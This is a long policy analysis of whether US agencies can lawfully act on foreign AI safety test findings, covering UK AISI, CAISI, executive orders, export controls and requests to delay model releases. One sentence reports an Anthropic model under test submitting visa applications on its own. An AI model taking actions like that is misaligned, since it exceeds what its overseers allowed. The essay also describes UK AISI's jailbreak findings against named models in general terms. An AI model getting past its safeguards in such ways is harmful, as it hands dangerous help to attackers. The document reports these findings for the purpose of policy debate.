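# Whether the United States government has legal power to act on foreign AI test findings

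## Foreign testers, American agencies and what counts as legal power

Since 2023, Britain and other countries have set up offices to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts ten countries besides Britain with similar bodies. American companies build many of the models these offices test, so a foreign government may be the first to learn that an American product is dangerous but have no authority over the company that made it. It can tell Washington, but what a US agency may lawfully do next depends on American statutes, and Congress wrote the most relevant ones for other purposes.

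Suppose that testers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) spend two weeks with an American company's model, which the company has trained to refuse dangerous requests. They find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and the model gives them working steps for a serious attack. A capable criminal could follow these steps, which go well beyond what a library would supply. The testers tell the company, and the British government tells the US government. The US government's legal power to act depends a good deal on where the model is at that moment.

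- Unreleased: the company has shown the model to testers and a few partners, and plans to launch it in three weeks.
- Hosted: customers already use the model over the internet, while the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) stay on the company's servers.
- Downloadable: the company has published the weights, so anyone can copy the model, run it privately and try to strip out the safeguards.

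The company can patch or switch off a hosted model, but nobody can do that to a downloadable one, because the copies are on machines the company does not control.

Foreign testers already find problems in American models. In 2026 Anthropic held its Mythos model back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that UK AISI tested the model and concluded that it could, with some reliability, run a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take people 20 hours. Besides testing capabilities, UK AISI looks for weak safeguards. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the safety documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6, and Anthropic with Mythos and Fable, each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by its American counterpart.

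### Two testing offices, neither of them a regulator

The British government founded UK AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued for a public body partly because only governments can run tests touching on national security, since those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee chair that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime.

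Britain's AI Security Institute is well funded and staffed by government standards, reporting £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its former parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, said in its 2025 to 2026 accounts that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that when Burnham's new government disbanded the department in July 2026, a minister told the Lords that the institute would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. That puts the institute close to the center of British power, but it still cannot compel a developer to do anything.

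The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, says that UK AISI "is not a regulator" and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to a model before release nor any action when the company and the government disagree about the danger. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* records an earlier promise to put the institute on a statutory footing, but that promise has not given it regulatory powers. Asked about such powers in July 2025, Clark replied for the government that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*, 2025).

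On October 19, 2026, British ministers tabled a new clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a measure for learning how AI-related cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation still to come. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it more broadly, as a power to inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require tests and penalize those who refuse. She argues that the power would cover developers whose models are used in British infrastructure. If an energy company uses a model, for example, its developer could count as a critical supplier. Even if she is right, the power would belong to British ministers, and an American agency would gain nothing from it except, perhaps, better-informed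 warnings.

Foreign warnings also depend on American goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. On October 12 the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government".

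UK AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a science agency within the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up, and the Trump administration renamed it but kept its testing mission. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million: $10 million that Congress appropriated and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. CAISI's staff still have a strong reputation. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models.

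CAISI's legal position is weaker than its technical one. Congress has not written its responsibilities into law, and according to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. That makes it easy for the administration to interfere with its work. In April 2026 the White House removed its newly chosen head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, and by the end of the month Republican Senator Ted Budd was calling for publication to resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary commission a study of, among other things, what additional authority CAISI needs.

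So the office best able to understand a British finding has no power to act on it. Other parts of the Commerce Department do have powers, including the bureau that licenses exports. A US official with the British report needs to know which office has which power, and which law grants it.

### Where an agency gets its power

A federal agency has the powers Congress gives it by statute. However serious the danger, an official who orders a company to do something must be able to name the provision that allows the order, and a court can set the order aside if the provision does not cover it.

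The grants tend to be specific. Ball and Frazier describe one that could matter in the hypothetical case. Under the Homeland Security Act, officials can make extra help available if they judge that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can then draw on a response fund to pay for vulnerability checks, threat hunting and network protection. If the British finding concerned an attack on hospital computers, this power might be very useful. But the money would go to the hospitals, and the fund gives the agency no power over the developer. It would also be of little use if the attack were biological.

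The president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use their existing powers, or to use them faster, but the order cannot by itself create new powers to fill such gaps. The classic example is from 1952, when President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court held that authority for the order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and found it in neither.

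President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, which removed the instruction to use the statute in that way but left the statute in force. His own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a new model. It does not require licensing or preclearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

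The remaining possible source of legal power is contract. A company can agree to do things that no statute requires, and the government can hold it to the enforceable terms it signed, but it cannot demand more than those terms or bind a company that never signed. CAISI's parent agency made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these did not include every frontier developer. Agreeing to let the government test a model also does not commit a company to delay the launch if the test goes badly. In the unreleased variant, a company could comply fully with an access agreement, read the British and American results, and still launch on schedule.

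Companies often cooperate even when the law doesn't require it. Ball and Frazier think much of the pressure to do so would come from fear of headlines about a lab that skipped federal testing before a wave of cyberattacks, and they may well be right about the large developers. But this pressure isn't legal power, and a company can refuse once it decides that complying would be worse for it than the bad publicity.

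### Learning, delaying, withdrawing, punishing

People who call for government "authority over AI" can mean at least four different things, and an agency may have one without the others.

The British report will describe what the testers did, but American officials will probably also want to repeat the test, see the company's own results and find out who has access to the model. If the company declines, they need legal power to compel documents, testimony or access. That power would not let them block a launch. The Biden-era duty, for example, required developers to report but gave no official a veto over a launch. The draft Great American AI Act, a bill in the current Congress, is similarly limited. According to Transformer, it would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

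To delay a release, the government needs a rule or order that requires the developer to wait. Lawyers would call a general power to require testing or approval before release "pre-release authority." This power is most useful before a model is released, while few people have access to it. Once the model is public, the power can no longer delay its release, though it could still apply to the next model.

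Withdrawing a released model is also a different act because customers have come to depend on it. The company can withdraw the hosted variant by cutting off access. An order to withdraw the downloadable variant would have almost no effect, because even if an agency made the company take down its own copy, the thousands already downloaded would still work. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists safeguards for "irreversible release" separately from the power to halt deployment.

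The government can punish a company after the fact only if the company broke a rule. If no law forbade releasing a model with weak safeguards, a British finding that the safeguards are weak does not prove an offense. Criminal law does apply to anyone who uses the model to attack someone, and Executive Order 14409 directs the Justice Department to prioritize AI-assisted cybercrime. That helps somewhat, but it doesn't change the developer's legal position.

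The four tend to be confused in political argument. An open letter to the Senate dated September 16, 2026, published by ARI (2026) (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) and signed by many organizations, centrally demands "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". A standard can be enforceable because an agency may block a launch that fails it, or because the agency may fine the company a year later. Only the first power would let the official who has a British report three weeks before a launch stop it.

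### No statute requires approval

No federal statute requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service treated federal testing requirements as something for Congress to consider, and Congress has made little progress since. On November 19, a bipartisan group of 26 House members launched an AI safety caucus whose leaders were still calling for basic guardrails (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

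Drugs and aircraft are regulated differently. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company sells it, and the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an aircraft design. Either regulator can act on a foreign warning by withdrawing the drug's approval or grounding the aircraft, because the product needs its permission to be on the market.

The missing statute mainly changes what happens if the government does nothing. A new drug stays off the market unless the drug regulator acts, whereas the unreleased model launches in three weeks if no federal agency does. Officials who want a different result have to find a legal power, justify using it and be ready to defend it before the company's launch date.

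Whether any existing law gives the government enough power is contested. Ball and Frazier argued in May 2026 that the administration had no clear authority to make developers submit to vetting. They thought the Defense Production Act was an unlikely and unstable basis, and they briefly dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act as a stretch that courts would probably reject. Export control law was not among the three statutes they considered, but a month later the Commerce Department used it to force two Anthropic models offline. This shows that an agency may try to act under another law even when no statute requires developers to get approval. It does not refute Ball and Frazier's argument, because a power to restrict particular models is not a power to make every developer submit to review before launch.

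## Receiving a finding from abroad

An American official needs no special legal power to read a British test report. But no American statute specifies where Britain should send one or what the official who receives it should do next. The two governments rely on a memorandum between their testing offices and on people in London knowing whom to contact.

### The 2024 memorandum

On April 1, 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and British Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) describes it as a partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes, now called UK AISI and CAISI. The US Commerce Department's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* adds that the institutes would share information, exchange expert staff and jointly develop tests for the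 most advanced models.

Two weeks after the memorandum was signed, a minister told MPs which joint activities the two sides "intend" to carry out, beginning with a shared approach to evaluating models, according to the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). British officials deliberately use verbs like "intend" in memorandums, which are for arrangements they don't want to be binding in international law, and keep "shall" for treaties. The Senate never approved the memorandum as a treaty and Congress passed no law to carry it out, so an American court would have nothing to enforce. Britain can withhold a finding, and CAISI can leave a British email unanswered, without legally breaching the memorandum. The bureau that licenses exports is in the same department as CAISI, but it has no role in the partnership, which is between the institutes.

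Under the arrangement, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, both before release. A joint test is probably the best way to get a finding across the Atlantic, because the American testers see the failure themselves instead of having to trust a foreign report.

Later arrangements have added little. In September 2025 the two governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, another memorandum, which included a partnership between CAISI and UK AISI on measuring and understanding advanced models. Washington suspended work on the deal that December during a trade dispute. In the summer of 2026, Transformer wrote that the institutes "technically" still had a memorandum to share research and model testing.

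Britain has since renewed its partnership with Canada. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), from October 13, puts more emphasis on sharing information about frontier AI risks and mentions coordinated evaluations. Two days earlier, a newspaper had revealed that Washington would again let American developers show unreleased models to British testers.

### What British testers found in 2026

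*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes two notable British results. In April, UK AISI's testers found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in under six hours. A jailbreak is universal if adding the same text to many different requests, sometimes in unrelated fields, gets forbidden answers.

The other concerned Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos that Anthropic released to the public in June. UK AISI needed only hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange. Within days it had extended the jailbreak to tasks in which the model works as an agent over many steps.

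These times are short by recent standards. As recently as January, attackers spent more than 1,700 hours on a set of Anthropic's defenses without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, UK AISI developed a stronger method of attack, which CNAS credits with making jailbreaks much easier to find. The January test involved different attackers and a different system, so the ratio of 1,700 to six isn't meaningful. The British times also come from some of the world's best attackers, and an ordinary criminal might take months or give up.

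An official would need to know more than the time. CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, whether it survives long agent tasks, how dangerous the resulting material is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The published British results partly cover the first two criteria. GPT-5.5's jailbreak was universal, and Fable 5's reached agent tasks. The results contain much less about the other two, which matter most to anyone deciding whether to disrupt a company's launch. In the hypothetical case, the British report addresses the danger, but officials would still have to ask how many people could repeat what the testers did.

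UK AISI usually tells the developer what it finds. Anthropic then included the Fable 5 result in the model card, the safety document it published with the model, where US officials could read it. No US agency is publicly known to have acted on either finding.

The Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 within days of its release, after a report from Amazon. The American and British governments had both reviewed the model before launch, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. Nobody has published enough to show why the department acted after Amazon's report and not before. Washington may listen to companies and ignore allies. Anthropic may also have fixed what the British testers found before the launch, leaving nothing to act on, or Amazon may simply have known whom to call.

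### Contracts and secrecy

UK AISI sees unreleased models because developers let it, and developers can attach confidentiality terms to that access. The memorandum does not release the institute from those terms. If a contract restricts test results to the company, UK AISI needs the company's permission to send them to CAISI. It would do better to get that permission before testing starts than after it has found something that could embarrass the company.

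Developers now have a reason to want stricter terms. In June a report of a jailbreak led to an order that took two Anthropic models off the market. A company that expects British results to reach an American agency with that kind of power may give UK AISI less access, or give it later. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing the institute's dependence on developers' goodwill would require legislation.

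Once the report arrives, American law also limits how CAISI can share it. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's confidential business information without legal authorization. The Act should not stop CAISI from reading the report, but it could complicate warning other developers. Such a warning might be valuable because a jailbreak that works on one company's model may work on another's. For that reason, CNAS wants the government to test each newly reported jailbreak against models from across the industry.

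Classification is harder to work around. If a finding about cyberattacks draws on British intelligence about what hostile states can already do, the British government might mark the report secret. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classified information, presumes that unauthorized disclosure of information a foreign government shared in confidence would damage national security. It also requires American officials to protect the material at least as strictly as the country that supplied it does. Officials can show it only to people with the right clearance and a need to see it.

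The developer's engineers may not have clearances, though they will often know about the problem already because the testers told them. The official is in a worse position, because she may have a secret report that justifies action and be unable to show the company or the public what is in it. Defending an order in court on such evidence raises further problems. Britain could help by sending both a classified version and a short unclassified summary that the official can pass on. Intelligence agencies do this routinely, but it requires somebody in London to think about how an American agency would use the finding.

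The June halt to CAISI's own publications adds to this. A month earlier, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department had removed without explanation a section of its website describing CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. Transformer's sources said CAISI kept testing during the halt, so it could still receive a British report, repeat the tests and brief other officials. But it could not publish an assessment confirming or disputing the British result. Members of Congress, state regulators and hospital security teams would have to rely on whatever the developer chose to put in its safety documents.

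### Whether developers may show models to foreign governments

Foreign testers also can't share findings about a model they never receive. In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had seen them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a senior official's explanation to Politico that the developers are American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models.

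Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the British institute. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month the company had not submitted a model for testing there.

Stan describes a request from the White House, but Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House "ordered" companies to stop. The difference matters legally because only an order needs a statute behind it. It may have mattered less to Anthropic, which had lost access to its own market for weeks that summer after a dispute with the same administration.

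The administration backed down in October. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report, says developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Butcher credits lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan.

That settled what developers could do in October, but what they have agreed to remains unclear because the relevant document is secret. Executive Order 14409 led to a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, which the White House finalized in August. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had still not released it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in Lawfare two days after news of the reversal, still listed as open questions whether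 the framework precludes sharing models with foreign governments, which models it covers, and who has access to the text. In the title, Conner calls the system "de facto" licensing.

The September official's comment suggests that the framework, or some policy alongside it, puts American review first. That would fit the case of Fable 5, which both governments reviewed before release. Going first would be much milder than banning foreign sharing, but it could still delay foreign testing a lot. If American testers used the full 30 days of early access that the executive order invites, and UK AISI could start only afterwards, its two weeks of testing would begin on launch day. UK AISI would then find the jailbreak in a model that customers were already using, or whose weights anyone could download.

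If the framework contains a ban, its legal force would depend on what the companies signed. A voluntary framework cannot bind a developer that never joined it, and even one that joined may have made only a political promise. By contrast, the June order used export control law to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, inside or outside the United States. Those terms would have shut out UK AISI's testers too.

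### Who in Washington would get the warning

If Britain has the finding, the developer's permission to share it and an unclassified summary, it still has to choose a recipient. CAISI is the obvious choice under the memorandum. If the finding concerns cyberattacks, Britain could also use the long-standing channel between its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, and the US National Security Agency. A biological finding has no obvious second route. Neither CAISI nor the NSA licenses exports.

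In June CNAS called for a standing process, run by CAISI and the NSA, to take in reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce them and assess how severe they are. It would also coordinate information-sharing across the government and decide when it was safe to publish.

Part of this may soon exist. In October the Trump administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report rogue behavior by their products and fix it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the instruction to an incident in which an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

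The system is for reports from companies, so a British warning might reach it only if UK AISI told the developer and the developer told Michael's office. That could be quick, but it would let the company describe its own weakness to the government, and a company three weeks from a launch has a motive to call it minor. It is also doubtful that companies have a legal duty to report. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on October 15. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the meeting instead commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and started a 120-day window for the task force's work. That window closes in mid-February 2027.

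No law requires an American agency to investigate a foreign test finding, or even acknowledge it. Courts can sometimes order an agency to act, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific actions that the law requires the agency to take. If an official ignored the British warning, neither the British government nor a worried hospital could get a court to make her respond.

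A warning can also reach people who understand it but go no further. In Britain, the testers have a short route to the prime minister through UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, who is also his AI adviser. On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) warned that current safety techniques "have significant limitations", a passage quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he asked the institute to publish it that afternoon and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The letter reached the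 prime minister, but it was a general warning about the pace of AI, so it doesn't show that Britain would handle a finding about one model well.

In June, CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model at the center of the dispute days before the model went offline, and CAISI's head, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's capabilities. Transformer concludes that these evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which came from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If Britain sent its finding only to CAISI, the finding would start with similarly little influence.

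The British government can appeal to officials above CAISI, as it did when it sought to regain its access to American models. That took 17 days. If a warning sent three weeks before a launch took as long, American officials would have four days to act on it.

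## Asking the developer to delay, fix or withdraw a model

A US official who has the British report can ask the developer to postpone the model's launch and doesn't need to cite a statute to do so. Officials made several such requests in 2026, and the companies often agreed. The official could point to testing agreements that the largest developers have signed, an executive order and the secret framework that followed it, and an accord that the companies' leaders signed at the White House. None of these is known to require a developer to wait.

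### What the testing agreements provide

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. Like the pact between the two testing offices, they were memorandums of understanding, so they may not be enforceable. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

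Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate a model before its public release, assess it again afterwards and do related research. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the testing can take place in classified facilities, which would help if Britain had marked its report secret.

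The version without safeguards could be especially useful to the official, because testing it shows what the model can do when safeguards fail, as they did in the British jailbreak. If CAISI had already tested that version, it might know within a day whether the attack in the British report was an isolated case or one of many that the model could help with.

When a test finds a problem, CAISI can tell the developer and other agencies, but the developer decides what to do. NIST mentions "voluntary product improvements" and does not mention any power to stop a release. A company will often be glad to fix a jailbreak because it has told its customers that the safeguards work, though postponing a launch is much more to ask of it.

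Meta was not among the five companies that NIST and MeriTalk named in May, so it may not have made even these commitments.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the order calls the Department of War) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process for reviewing advanced models. It doesn't mention CAISI. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

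The process starts with a classified set of benchmarks, or standard tests, for measuring a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies use them to set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting several other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether their models qualify, because the criteria are secret. The public also can't comment on the criteria, though it usually can on a federal standard.

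The British report might lead the NSA to look more closely at the model, but it wouldn't by itself make the model a covered one. The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so if the jailbroken model gave working steps for a biological attack, those steps wouldn't count toward designation. Even for a cyberattack, the benchmarks measure what a model can do, whereas a jailbreak is a failure of its safeguards. The quality of those safeguards doesn't determine whether a model meets the NSA's threshold.

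The order told the agencies to design a voluntary framework for covered models. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

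The 30 days also end earlier than most accounts suggest, on the date the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. In the unreleased variant, the company has already shown its model to a few partners. If they count as trusted partners, the 30 days ended before the official received the British report. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review may be too short to identify the risks and will leave gaps if major developers decline to participate.

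The last clause of section 3 of the order says that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what section 3 authorizes, although people sometimes describe it as a ban on licensing. Section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws give to agencies. The order therefore neither creates nor removes power to block a model, so the Commerce Department was free to use export control law against Anthropic later that month.

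A developer also can't enforce the no-licensing clause, because under Section 5 the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that felt it was being made to seek permission would need some other ground to sue, such as that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority.

### The secret framework and the September accord

The White House says it finished the framework on August 1. Later that month, the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the still-secret text under the Freedom of Information Act. On September 1 the group sued the Commerce and Treasury departments and two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the group wants to know what the framework contains, which companies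 have joined and what legal authority supports it. It also asked the court for a preliminary injunction, which could get the documents released sooner.

Winning a Freedom of Information Act case might not reveal much, because the Act lets agencies withhold properly classified material and companies' confidential business information. A framework built on classified benchmarks could contain a lot of both.

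Protect Democracy also objects that the administration set up the process without "legal authority of any kind". This objection is weak if the process really is voluntary, because officials don't need a statute to invite a company to a meeting. It is much stronger if, as Allen writes, the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get them.

Allen describes the framework as covering certain models whose code the developers do not release to the public. If he is right, it may not cover models with publicly downloadable weights, even though review before release matters most for those models.

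Trump and the leaders of several companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the accord at the White House on September 29. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the companies promised "robust internal controls" and an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work. Each company is also to have a board committee to review the auditor's reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

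Under these terms, an auditor who finds a serious weakness reports it to the company's own directors. The directors could postpone a launch, but they also answer to shareholders who want the revenue. None of the reported terms provides for sending the auditor's findings to CAISI or lets an official act on them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but its text says that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, which suggests that the signatures are not legally binding.

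### What happened when officials asked

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview, a version of its Mythos model, only to a select group of companies. Ball and Frazier recount that the federal government also got access after negotiations with the White House. The White House opposed wider access, so the dispute was about who else could use a model that some companies already had.

In late June 2026, before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to release it first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration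 wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and reportedly wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

OpenAI agreed. On June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 organizations, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government cleared them after OpenAI shared the names of customers and officials gave feedback. CAISI did more testing, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The preview was followed by a broad release 13 days later, on July 9, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

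Two days before that, a source had said that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That is correct as a description of the executive order, but it is harder to reconcile with a company sending its customers' names to the government for clearance.

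OpenAI may have agreed partly because the delay did little to disrupt its plans. It had already planned two more weeks of human testing before the full launch, and Altman told employees he hoped to release the model a "couple of weeks later". OpenAI's own safety policy doesn't seem to have required the limits. The company said the model had not reached the policy's critical level for cyber risk, because in tests against Firefox and Chrome the model found the beginnings of an exploit but didn't produce a working one.

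Fear may have played a part too. Two weeks before the preview, the Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline after Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5. OpenAI was already working with the administration on the release by then, so fear can't be the whole explanation, but Altman will have noticed what happened to his competitor. OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of government access process to become the "long-term default".

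Later in the year, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research as well. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both companies had told the government. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the New York Times story that made the request public in December. The agency reportedly wanted the companies to stop this research and leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency.

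Accounts differ on whether all the companies paused. Reuters' sources, in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all had, Anthropic in October and Google in November. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, wrote that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had paused any work (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and were strengthening safeguards so that their models, including internal ones, would not help to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA said it was "not slowing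 down advances in technology, contrary to reports" (The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms*, 2026). The agency's denial is very general and the Reuters account is much more specific, so the companies probably did stop at least some of the work.

Nobody has publicly named a statute authorizing the request. The NSA has also shared proposed rules with the companies, which would require security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work and let the agency see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Altman seemed to accept the proposals, saying on a podcast that decisions about who does such work, and who sees the results, were ones "the government correctly has decided they get to make".

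Officials hardly need legal power over a company whose chief executive is so willing to cooperate, but Altman can't consent for other developers, some of them abroad. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway. One source said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that, by some estimates, Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. A company that worries about losing its lead may be less willing to agree next time.

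### Whether this amounts to licensing

Ball and Frazier doubted in May that the administration could make vetting mandatory, but they thought it could get what it needed by agreement. Under their proposal, developers would let CAISI test a model for two or three weeks before general release. In return, the companies would get a fixed period of testing and a better chance of avoiding a mandatory system, and agencies would have to protect what they learned as carefully as they protect reports of software flaws from outside researchers. Otherwise the companies would conclude that cooperating leads to leaks.

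The GPT-5.6 episode resembled this plan in that CAISI did the testing and the delay was about as long as the plan proposed. But OpenAI had no published end date, and the government took an interest in its customer list as well as its model. Ball has since become a vocal critic. Roytburg and Nolan report his view that since Mythos the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime with "no consistent rules". This is compatible with his May article, which was about what the law allows, because his later complaint is about what officials do.

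Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, agrees with Conner, calling this "a licensing system in disguise" and saying it may be worse than an open one. He dislikes the Food and Drug Administration's drug approval process but notes that it has technical grounds, some due process and congressional oversight. With Fable 5, the public never learned what made the model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough, and Anthropic got the restrictions lifted through private talks.

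Londoño also argues that companies which refuse the tests will probably face retaliation through any available legal tool. His main example doesn't quite support this. By his own account, Anthropic said it had worked with officials to test the model and had received assurances that it was safe, but the government imposed the export controls anyway. The case is better evidence that taking the tests doesn't protect a company. That may be a more serious problem for the voluntary approach, because Ball and Frazier's main argument for taking part was that it would protect companies from something worse.

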